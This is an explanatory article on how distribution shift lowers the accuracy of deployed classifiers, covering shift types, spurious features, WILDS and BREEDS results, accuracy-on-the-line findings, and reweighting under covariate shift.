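# How distribution shift lowers the accuracy of deployed classifiers, and how unlabeled target data is used to recover it

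## How training data and deployment data can differ

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a photo as a deer, an email as spam, or a piece of tissue as containing tumor. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labeled examples (supervised learning). Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use. Such shifts are common, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or the software moves to a hospital that contributed no training images, and accuracy often falls even though the model is unchanged.

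One example is the tumor detection task in *WILDS*, a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021). The task uses lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. Each input x is a 96-by-96-pixel patch of a slide, and the label y records whether the patch contains tumor. The hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan tissue, and staining is probably the largest difference.

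The simplest way to build a classifier for this task is to gather labeled patches from some of the hospitals and adjust the network's parameters to minimize its average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) on those patches. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it is the baseline that more sophisticated methods must outperform. Researchers who study distribution shift also call it source-only training, because it uses labeled data from the source distribution and no data from the target distribution, which the classifier will face in deployment.

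To check the result, developers hold back a random share of the labeled patches and measure accuracy on those. Because the split is random, held-out accuracy is a fair estimate of accuracy on further patches from the same hospitals. If p(x, y) is the source distribution over inputs and labels and q(x, y) is the target distribution, held-out accuracy estimates how often the classifier is right on pairs from p, whereas accuracy at a new hospital is how often it is right on pairs from q. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that clinical deployment often breaks the assumption that these two accuracies are equal. On the patches from Koh and colleagues, a source-only model scored 93.2% on held-out data from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one.

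### Four types of shift

Any joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is the share of each class, p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x|y) is how often each input occurs within a class. The standard types of shift are mostly assumptions about which of these factors changed and which stayed the same.

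In **covariate shift**, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. A new hospital might send more patches of fatty tissue, though a patch of a given appearance is as likely to contain tumor there as anywhere else. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains why this can lower accuracy even though the right answer for every input stays the same. A model fitted to finite data may learn a simple function that works where source inputs are dense and fails where they are sparse, and the target inputs may be concentrated in the sparse region. If the source contained no fatty patches, the model's accuracy on them depends largely on chance.

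In **label shift**, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. For example, tumor may become rarer or more common while tumor patches look the same as before. Suppose a pattern of dark, crowded nuclei appears in 40% of tumor patches and 10% of normal ones. If half of all patches contain tumor, a patch with this pattern has an 80% chance of containing tumor, by Bayes' rule. At a screening clinic where only 10% of patches contain tumor, that chance falls to 31%, so a classifier that labels every patch with the pattern "tumor" would mislabel 69% of them.

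Label shift changes p(y|x), which covariate shift holds fixed, so the two assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August on data where 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Under covariate shift, the model's probability for each X-ray still holds. Under label shift, the model relies on an outdated base rate and predicts pneumonia too rarely, so the true rate is probably above 5%. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that both assumptions can hold at once in special cases, such as when the input determines the label with certainty.

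Whether covariate shift or label shift is the more plausible assumption depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the way causes produce effects tends to stay the same when the frequency of the causes changes. Disease causes the appearance of tissue, which favors a stable p(x|y) and hence label shift. But labels do not always record the disease itself. Castro and colleagues contrast a biopsy result, which would not change if the image were edited, with a doctor's judgment that the image looks "suspicious", which could. Tumor patches might fit either assumption, depending on whether the label came from a laboratory test or from a pathologist looking at the image.

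**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), typically because the meaning of the label has changed. For example, pathologists at one hospital might count a few isolated cancer cells as tumor while those at another do not, so identical patches get different labels. This definition also covers label shift, which changes p(y|x) too. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) avoids the overlap by also requiring p(x) to stay fixed where inputs cause labels, and p(y) to stay fixed where labels cause inputs. Precise definitions were needed because, as the paper found, researchers were using the same terms for incompatible things, including one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x).

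**Subpopulation shift** is a change in the proportions of the groups that make up the data. If P_g is the distribution within group g, the source is the sum of a_g P_g and the target is the sum of b_g P_g, with different weights a and b. The classes are the same, but one kind of tumor or patient makes up a larger share than before. Koh and colleagues use the term only when every group appeared in training. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it more broadly, to cover a rare class, a rare attribute such as an unusual stain, an attribute entirely missing from the training data, and an attribute that is correlated with the label in training but not in deployment.

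Covariate shift and label shift get more attention than their frequency in practice would justify, partly because each has a known correction by reweighting.

### A case that fits no pure type

The proportions of the classes and the appearance of each class can change at the same time. Suppose the share of tumor patches at a hospital rises from 10% to 30% over two years, as in label shift. Over the same period, the hospital begins giving more patients chemotherapy before surgery, which changes how surviving tumor cells look, and the average age of its patients rises, so normal lymph nodes contain more fat.

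The label shift assumption now fails because the appearance of both classes has changed along with their proportions. The covariate shift assumption fails too, because tumor is three times as common, so many patches that look the same as before are more likely to be tumor. Concept shift in the broad sense applies, but it is almost uninformative because it doesn't specify anything that stayed the same. Subpopulation shift fits best, since each group of patients with the same age, treatment and diagnosis may look as it did before, with only its share changed. This works only if the groups are fine enough and the source data included some patients who had the treatment.

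In real cases, several properties of the data can change together. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, give the example of COVID-19, where the rate of positive cases changed alongside treatment protocols, the ages of the infected and the genetics of the virus. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes a model that performed worse outside its home institution, Duke. In the test data, 36 of 78 cases were malignant at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, the prevalence of a disease's causes varies between clinical sites. This may be a general reason why such changes occur together, since a different mix of causes can easily bring a different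 mix of patients and symptoms.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors change because they consider them rarer than the pure types and currently impossible to solve. The medical evidence does not support the claim that they are rarer. Garg and colleagues study an intermediate case, which they call relaxed label shift, in which p(y) may change freely but p(x|y) may change only by a limited amount. They concede that this limit is hard to verify from finite data. Despite this weakness, relaxed label shift describes most hospitals better than label shift alone.

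### How a model comes to depend on the wrong feature

A small calculation shows why a model with excellent held-out accuracy can collapse on target data. Suppose half of all patches contain tumor, and every patch is stained either purple or pink. In the source data, tumor patches are nearly always purple and normal ones nearly always pink, perhaps because the hospital that treats most of the cancer uses a different dye, so color agrees with the label 95% of the time. In the target data, color agrees with the label 50% of the time, which is chance. Cell shape indicates the correct label 85% of the time in both datasets.

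| Patches | Share in source | Share in target | Accuracy using color | Accuracy using shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor, purple | 47.5% | 25% | 100% | 85% |
| Tumor, pink | 2.5% | 25% | 0% | 85% |
| Normal, pink | 47.5% | 25% | 100% | 85% |
| Normal, purple | 2.5% | 25% | 0% | 85% |
| All source patches | 100% | – | 95% | 85% |
| All target patches | – | 100% | 50% | 85% |

A model that uses color scores 95% in the source and 50% in the target because color is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the source but not in the target. Training worked as intended, since source-only training favors the features that best predict the source labels, and color predicts them better than shape does. Comparing models on a held-out source test set compounds the problem, because the color model scores ten points higher there than the shape model.

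Training on both features does not reduce the loss of accuracy in this example. If the two features' errors are independent within each class, the features indicate different classes on 18.5% of source patches, and color is right in 77% of those cases. The most accurate possible source classifier therefore always predicts the class that color indicates, just as a model using color alone would.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched the classes. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all distinguished the original classes, so testing on similar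 images could not have shown which of them the network used. The paper also describes a pneumonia model that could identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. Combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate let the model predict pneumonia reasonably well despite learning little about the disease.

Tissue slides also carry marks of the hospital they came from. A network turns each input into a vector of features, its representation, before its final classification layer. To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the fixed representation as input. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 large pathology models and found that all of them were susceptible to these marks. Linear probes on the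 models' features identified the hospital a sample came from with 88–98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study.

A successful probe proves that the information is present, but a tumor classifier may not use it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers do in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, with an experiment similar to the color example. They took slides from two hospitals, kept the number of training slides fixed, and raised the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in steps from zero to the maximum the data allowed. The test slides never had this correlation. Across six pathology models with frozen parameters and four datasets, accuracy generally fell as the training correlation rose, though two models lost notably little accuracy on one breast cancer dataset. On lymph node slides, with one of the two methods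 for pooling patches into a slide-level prediction, accuracy averaged over all the correlation levels was 79% for the best model and 55% for the worst, where guessing gives 50%. These averages also depend on how well each model does the task without the correlation, so they don't measure the size of the drop.

Developers can sometimes break a spurious link with augmentation, which means randomly changing inputs in ways that should not affect their labels, such as rotating a tumor patch or altering its tint. A model trained on randomly recolored patches can no longer reach 95% accuracy by using color. To choose this augmentation, though, someone has to know or guess that color is the problem.

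These shifts are natural, unlike those caused by an attack. An attacker searches for a change to the input, often one too small to see, that changes a particular model's answer. The effect of a new scanner doesn't depend on the model, and next month's image patches from it will probably resemble this month's, so a sample of target inputs is worth collecting. An attacker, however, can respond to whatever the defender learned from the sample.

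### What data the learner has

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has labeled pairs from p(x, y) and unlabeled inputs from q(x), and the aim is high accuracy on q(x, y). In the tumor example, the labeled pairs are patches from the source hospitals with their labels, and the unlabeled inputs are slides from the new hospital.

Semi-supervised learning also combines labeled and unlabeled data, but both come from the same distribution, as when a hospital has labels for only a few of the slides in its own archive. The unlabeled inputs improve the estimate of p(x) for that distribution but give no information about any other. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that a better estimate can help when labels cause inputs, because p(x) then holds information about p(y|x), but cannot help when inputs cause labels. It is easy to violate the same-distribution assumption without noticing. Castro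 and colleagues cite evidence that semi-supervised learning can lower accuracy when the labeled and unlabeled sets have different class proportions.

Domain generalization uses no target data. The model is typically trained on labeled data from several domains, such as several hospitals, and must perform well on a new one. Koh and colleagues set up their tumor task this way. Only the variety among the training hospitals can help the model generalize, but any hospital can use the model without first collecting slides to adapt it.

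Unlabeled target data help, but only to a limited extent. Lipton and colleagues state that adaptation is impossible without some assumption about what the source and target share, and the color example shows why. Color and cell shape point to the same answer on 81.5% of source patches but only 50% of target patches, a drop that can be detected without labels. But the target patches would look exactly the same if color had stayed 95% reliable and shape had become worthless, so unlabeled data can't be used to distinguish the two situations.

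## How much accuracy is lost: WILDS and BREEDS

Measuring a loss of accuracy requires labeled target data, which most deployments lack, so much of what researchers know about the size of these losses comes from benchmarks. Even with labels, comparing accuracy on the source and target data can mislead. The tumor classifier from Koh and colleagues lost 22.9 points at a new hospital, but some of that loss may be because the new hospital's patches are harder for any classifier, even one trained on them.

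### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the target

A model trained to find wheat heads in photos of European fields may do badly on photos of North American fields. Some of the error may come from harder images rather than from distribution shift, because wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to pick out whatever the training data.

Let A(p→q) be the accuracy of a model trained on the source p and tested on the target q. The obvious gap then splits into two parts:

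A(p→p) − A(p→q) = [A(p→p) − A(q→q)] + [A(q→q) − A(p→q)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, or how much worse models do on the target even when they train on it. The second is the accuracy lost by training on the wrong distribution, which is roughly the part that adaptation could recover. Koh and colleagues call the comparison on the left "train-to-train", because the in-distribution score comes from a model trained and tested on source data. They call the comparison in the second bracket, which changes only the training data, "test-to-test".

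WILDS compares a model trained on other cell types with one trained on liver tissue, using a genomics dataset that was eventually left out of the benchmark. The task was to predict where a regulatory protein called MAX binds to DNA in liver tissue. Performance was measured by average precision, which rewards ranking true binding sites above the rest. The model trained on other cell types scored 68.3 on those cell types and 45.0 on liver, while the model trained on liver reached only 57.6 on liver. So 10.7 of the 23.3 lost points reflect the difficulty of the liver data, which are noisier, and 12.6 reflect the shift. This split is approximate because the liver model learned from one cell type and the other model from six.

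A fair test-to-test comparison needs about as many labeled examples from the target as from the source, and none of the datasets in the benchmark had enough. The usual substitute is "mixed-to-test", which trains a model on a mixture of source and target data, usually keeping the total amount about the same, and tests it only on the target. The mixed model and the source-trained model are tested on the same data, so a difficult target lowers both scores. This comparison may understate the accuracy lost to the shift, because the mixed model has to fit two distributions at once.

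For the tumor task, Koh and colleagues moved one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose 11.9 points, from 71.0% to 82.9%, which is about half the train-to-train gap. One slide is a small sample, so a model trained with plenty of labels from that hospital would probably do better still, and the shift probably lowers accuracy by more than 12 points. Methods that use unlabeled data can also be compared with this gain of about 12 points from labeling a single slide.

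The train-to-train comparison can also underestimate the loss. In another task, the model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, and the target data are new experimental batches. The train-to-train gap was 6.0 points (35.9% to 29.9%), but a mixed model scored 39.8% on the new batches, a gap of 9.9 points. The new batches happened to contain slightly more of a cell type that the models found easy, which hid part of the loss.

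### The WILDS results

*WILDS* has ten datasets, and a later extension adds unlabeled data. The table below gives source-only results for five of the datasets. The other five cover genetic treatments, molecules, wheat, poverty mapping and code completion.

| Dataset | Task and shift | Metric | Comparison | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumor in tissue patches; new hospital | Average accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 |
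| iWildCam | Animal species in photos; new cameras | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images; later years and different regions | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments; demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average against worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Amazon | Star ratings of reviews; new users | 10th-percentile user accuracy | Average against 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |

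The gaps in the last two columns are not comparable from row to row, because both the metric and the comparison change.

The 16-point drop in macro F1 on iWildCam is one of the easier results to interpret. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species and then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The comparison is train-to-train, so a difference in difficulty between the source and target sets could affect the result. But Koh and colleagues divided hundreds of cameras at random between source and target, so neither set should be much harder than the other, and the drop is probably close to the loss caused by moving to new cameras.

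FMoW combines a shift in time with a shift in region. The model learns 62 categories of building and land use from images taken before 2013, and the test images date from 2016 onward. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.0%, but in Africa it fell from 69.1% to 32.3%, while every other region stayed above 55%. Africa had been one of the two best regions on the earlier images, so testing on those images would not have revealed the problem. The gap in worst-region accuracy was 26.0 points in the train-to-train comparison and 16.3 in the mixed-to-test comparison. Koh and colleagues suspect that label shift is partly responsible, since the African images contain far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere.

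CivilComments has the largest gap in the table, but some of the weakest evidence that shift caused it. The 56.0% is the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping groups of comments, each defined by one of eight demographic identities and one of two labels. The lowest of 16 scores will usually fall below the average even without a shift. Koh and colleagues could not check how well a model would do on each group with enough training data, because some groups are too small, and they note that annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities. Part of the gap also arises because toxic comments are rare overall. When Koh and colleagues weighted toxic and non-toxic comments equally in training, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%.

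The Amazon figure also needs care, because accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile is below the average by construction, unless every user's reviews are equally easy. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differed between users by similar amounts whether or not those users had appeared in training. The 18-point gap therefore mostly reflects unequal accuracy across users, and testing on new users adds little to it.

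For all of these results, Koh and colleagues tuned their models on labeled validation data from another shifted domain, such as a fourth hospital in the tumor task. This made the in-distribution scores slightly lower than they could have been. It also gave the "source-only" models some help that a developer with labels from only one setting would not have.

### Shifts that did little harm

Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops, so *WILDS* shows how much damage a real shift can do and gives no estimate of how much a typical one does. To their credit, they also reported shifts that they tried and rejected:

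- **Driving at night.** A model trained on a mix of day and non-day images had to say which of nine kinds of object, such as cars or traffic lights, appeared in a scene. It scored 87.1% on the mix and 89.7% on non-day images alone.
- **Driving in another state.** On the same task, a model trained in New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California.
- **Later product reviews.** A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 scored 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Training on the later years instead gained at most 1.1 points in any year.

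Accuracy also dropped only modestly under several shifts between users and years in Yelp reviews. The driving result, however, depends on the task. Earlier studies found losses on the same data when models had to locate or outline objects, which is harder at night than recognizing that a car is present.

Another rejected dataset had large gaps in performance that the shift did not cause. It records pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the task is to predict whether they had one. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians whom the model flagged had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians. Underrepresentation does not explain the gap, because Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops. When the model was trained only on stops of Black pedestrians, 13.1% of those it flagged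 had a weapon, so precision did not improve. Koh and colleagues conclude that the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and no method of domain adaptation would fix that noise.

This ambiguity is hard to resolve for commercial systems because outsiders can't run a mixed-to-test comparison on a product whose training data are private. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which language identification systems from IBM, Microsoft and Twitter did worse on African-American English, and in which speech recognition from several large companies made more errors for speakers of some races and dialects. Underrepresentation in the training data is a plausible cause. The cause is clearer for models that used hospital records, which lost performance when the data came from a different electronic health record system. The change of software could alter how staff recorded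 a patient's condition without altering the condition.

### BREEDS: new subgroups of familiar classes

A new hospital differs from the old ones in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a model's errors. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built shifts in which they knew exactly what had changed. They tested whether a model trained on some subgroups of a class would recognize other subgroups, such as breeds of dog it had not seen.

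BREEDS starts with ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted into 1,000 narrow classes, and groups similar classes into superclasses. The model has to predict only the superclass. BREEDS randomly assigns half of the original classes in each superclass to the source and the other half to the target. In one task, the source "dogs" are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the target "dogs" are Great Pyrenees and papillons. The source "bears" are sloth bears and American black bears, and the target "bears" are polar bears and brown bears. This is subpopulation shift in the broad sense, because the target subgroups are missing from the training data.

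ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy that organizes words by meaning, so its structure can be odd for a vision task. Umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings", for example, and the branch for dogs is 25 times as large as the one for cats. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that classes in a group look alike and groups at the same level are about equally specific.

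Dividing the subclasses at random solves much of the measurement problem, because both halves come from the same photo collection and neither should be harder on average. Subtracting target accuracy from source accuracy is therefore more trustworthy here than it is for hospitals.

The four tasks differ in breadth. The two "Entity" tasks cover all kinds of objects, and the other two cover only living or only non-living things. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network:

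| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

Santurkar and colleagues tested six network architectures and found that accuracy dropped by more than 30 points in most cases. The size of the drop depends partly on the benchmark designer's choice of target subclasses. Models lost considerably more accuracy when those subclasses were far from the source subclasses in the hierarchy than when they were close.

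BREEDS also tested people on its tasks to check that they were reasonable. Annotators saw 20 source images from each of two unnamed superclasses and then sorted new images into the two groups. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the new images came from the target, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the fall was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on source images but less accurate on target images. The annotators' results show that the target images contain enough information to solve the task. The experiment is a less fair test of learning from the source alone, because someone who sees 20 photos of bloodhounds and Pekinese will recognize them as dogs and already knows what other dogs look like.

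For the last column of the table, Santurkar and colleagues kept the network's representation fixed and retrained only its final layer (a linear probe) on labeled target images. This recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy for ResNet-50, so most of the information needed to classify the new subgroups was already in the representation, but the original final layer was not using it correctly. These figures are slightly optimistic because the retraining used the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy. Networks trained entirely on the target were still more accurate.

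That result is encouraging for adaptation without labels, because a method might recover a good deal of accuracy without learning an entirely new representation. The method would still have to find the right boundaries between classes without the labels this experiment used.

General-purpose robustness training did not close the gap. Learning to tolerate corrupted pixels does not necessarily teach a network what unfamiliar breeds have in common with familiar ones. Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on images with worst-case perturbations, randomly erased blocks, random noise or altered texture. The first two sometimes helped slightly. On Living-17, adding noise lowered a smaller network's target accuracy from 58.2% to 46.2%, and altering texture lowered it to 44.0%.

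### Accuracy on the line

In the *BREEDS* experiments, networks with higher source accuracy generally kept a larger share of it on the target. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a similar but much more exact pattern across many datasets. Their experiments involved more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, trained in many different ways. They tested each model on its training distribution and a shifted one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. On many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line.

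Both axes of these plots use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point of accuracy is harder to gain. R² measures how closely the points fit a line, and equals 1 for a perfect fit. R² was 0.996 between ImageNet and a later test set built to imitate how ImageNet was made, and 0.984 on FMoW. On iWildCam it was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, changing the amount of training data, the training time or the network's settings moved models along the line and almost never off it.

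Older theory had not predicted this. Its typical guarantee is that the two accuracies differ by no more than some distance between the distributions:

|A(p→p) − A(p→q)| ≤ d(p, q)

A large distance between the source and target distributions allows almost any target accuracy. The observed lines relating target accuracy to source accuracy lie well below the diagonal where the two would be equal, so models lose a lot of accuracy, but the loss is predictable from their source accuracy.

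Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical setting in which such a line appears. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the source input is yμ plus random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. In the target, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes γσ. Take a linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1. Its source accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), and its target accuracy satisfies

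Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) θ·Δ

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on the classifier, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ when d is large. All the classifiers then lie close to the same line. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% source accuracy gets about 81.5% on the target, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%.

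The argument requires Δ to be independent of θ. It fails if an attacker chooses the shift after seeing the model, and it may fail if pretraining data contain information about the shift. It also covers only linear classifiers on Gaussian data, so it shows how a line could arise but doesn't explain why one appears for photos of animals.

A method for handling distribution shift that raises target accuracy from 60% to 65% may simply have produced a better classifier, which moved up the existing line relating source and target accuracy. Only a model above the line handles the shift better than its source accuracy would predict, and researchers call its height above the line "effective robustness". Fine-tuning a model pretrained on ImageNet raised both source and target accuracy on FMoW but left the model on the line. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line from those trained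 from scratch. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites a related finding that the rate at which models agree with one another, which can be measured without labels, also tends to follow a line.

### When the line breaks

The tumor task is one of the clearest exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong augmentation did not remove the spread but reduced it considerably, which fits with staining being the main difference between hospitals.

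The 70.3% in the *WILDS* table is an average over ten runs with very uneven results. The standard deviation was 6.4 points, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point. Koh and colleagues conclude that some models do well at both the old and new hospitals, but that the training and validation data are not enough to identify them reliably. For a hospital choosing between two classifiers with equal source accuracy, the choice could matter more than the average loss in accuracy.

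Miller and colleagues suspect that similarity between patches from the same slide or hospital may contribute to the variation. Thousands of near-identical patches carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so the test set is effectively smaller than its patch count suggests. In an artificial experiment with CIFAR-10, reducing the effective size of the test set in this way greatly increased the variation.

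Another exception was CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction, where R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that its pixels varied and correlated in the same way, R² rose to 0.93. Their Gaussian model predicts this difference, which is some evidence that the model captures part of the mechanism.

In both exceptions, source accuracy becomes a poor guide to target accuracy. In the earlier example of color and cell shape, the color model has higher source accuracy but lower target accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues show that this reversal can occur across a collection of trained models when the training data contain wrong labels that the models memorize and the inputs also contain spurious or irrelevant features.

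In their first experiment, they trained networks to tell handwritten digits below five from the rest. They colored the digits so that color was correlated with the label, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained the networks until they made no errors on the training set. The target data had correct labels and a weaker correlation between color and label. Models with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy when few training labels were flipped, but lower target accuracy when many were.

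They repeated the test on a version of FMoW in which region was correlated with the label, training more than 400 models. With correct labels, the two accuracies rose together despite the spurious correlation. With a label noise rate of 0.5, one accuracy fell as the other rose among models that fit every training label. The relationship was still positive but weaker among models that had not fully fit the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

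A linear classifier shows why memorized errors can be so harmful. To fit a wrong label, the classifier must put weight on features that have nothing to do with the task but happen to distinguish that example. Suppose it uses k such features, each with a weight between τ and M in size, and the target shifts them in a direction that on average works against the classifier. Let γ measure how strongly it does so. The shift then lowers the score of a correctly classified positive example by at least τγk on average, while random variation in that change grows only like σM√k, where σ here measures the randomness of the shift. If C is the highest score that any positive example had to begin with, and τγk is at least C, the probability of an error on the target is at least

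1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = (τγk − C)² / (2σ²M²k)

For large k, Γ grows roughly in proportion to k, so a classifier that relies on many irrelevant features is almost certain to fail. On source data, those features may do little harm because their small effects tend to cancel out. Collecting more data may not help, because at a fixed rate of labeling errors, a larger dataset contains more errors to memorize. In simulations of the linear case, larger noisy datasets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

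Sanyal and colleagues added the label noise themselves, and a rate of 0.5 on FMoW is far above what a carefully labeled dataset would contain. Their experiments show that the line can reverse, but not how often it does so in practice. The early-stopping result also suggests a simple precaution for anyone with noisy labels: stopping training before the model fits every label.

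## What unlabeled data can reveal, and correction by reweighting

Suppose a new hospital's tissue patches come in two kinds, dark and pale, and neither kind resembles anything in the source data. In one possible world, every dark patch contains tumor and every pale patch is normal. In another, the labels are reversed. The unlabeled patches look the same in both worlds, so a method that uses only labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs will produce the same classifier in both. If that classifier is 90% accurate in the first world, it will be 10% accurate in the second, and no classifier can beat 50% in both.

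Collecting more unlabeled patches does not help distinguish the two worlds, because they differ only in q(y|x). Any method that adapts without target labels has to assume which world is the true one, and it can lower accuracy if that assumption is wrong.

### Two impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that covariate shift, the assumption that the right label for every input stays the same, does not guarantee successful adaptation, even when combined with either of two other common assumptions. The paper considers a learner that tries to match the best classifier in a fixed set H, such as all classifiers that apply a threshold to a single number.

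One of these common assumptions is that source and target inputs are similar, meaning that the following distance is small:

d(p, q) = 2 max |p(A) − q(A)|

Here p(A) and q(A) are the shares of source and target inputs that fall in a region A, and the maximum is over all regions where two classifiers in H disagree. The other is that a single classifier in H does well on both distributions, so that this quantity is small:

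λ = min [err_p(h) + err_q(h)]

The minimum is over all classifiers h in H, and err_p(h) and err_q(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. If d and λ are both small, source-only training already works, because every classifier in H satisfies

err_q(h) ≤ err_p(h) + d(p, q) + λ

A learner can estimate d from unlabeled inputs, but λ depends on the target labels. The two theorems show that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either a small d or a small λ. Both theorems hold for every ε > 0, every learning method, and any amount of labeled source data and unlabeled target data.

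- **Theorem 1.** Suppose that, within some part of the input space, the regions that classifiers in H label positive form a nested sequence of more than two, as they do for thresholds. Then there are cases with covariate shift and λ ≤ ε where the learner has at least a 1/2 probability of a target error of at least 1/2.
- **Theorem 2.** Suppose that the VC dimension of H (the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way) is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. Then there are cases with covariate shift and d ≤ ε where the learner does equally badly.

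The proofs construct two cases like the two hospitals above. For Theorem 2, Ben-David and colleagues place the source inputs at odd multiples of a tiny distance along a line and the target inputs at even multiples. Every interval contains nearly the same share of each, so d is tiny. But no input occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. The target labels could all be positive or all be negative, and nothing in the learner's data distinguishes the two cases.

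Most developers would expect neighboring points to share a label, and assuming this would rule out the construction. Requiring the two distributions to overlap would not rule it out, because, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, every missing point could have a very small probability and a sample of realistic size would still almost never include those points. The same is largely true of image patches, which rarely repeat exactly.

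Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they also found that in some settings most of that data can be unlabeled target inputs, so unlabeled data provably helps once the assumptions are strong enough.

### Reweighting under covariate shift

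If covariate shift does hold and the distributions overlap, there is a direct correction. The aim is a low average loss on the target, and q(y|x) = p(y|x), so for a classifier f with loss ℓ:

E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ q(x) p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ p(x) p(y|x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

= E_p[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The average target loss therefore equals a weighted average of the source loss. An input that is three times as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of 3. This method is called importance weighting, and Lipton and colleagues trace its use for covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. It requires p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0. If the source contains no fatty patches, no weight can make up for their absence.

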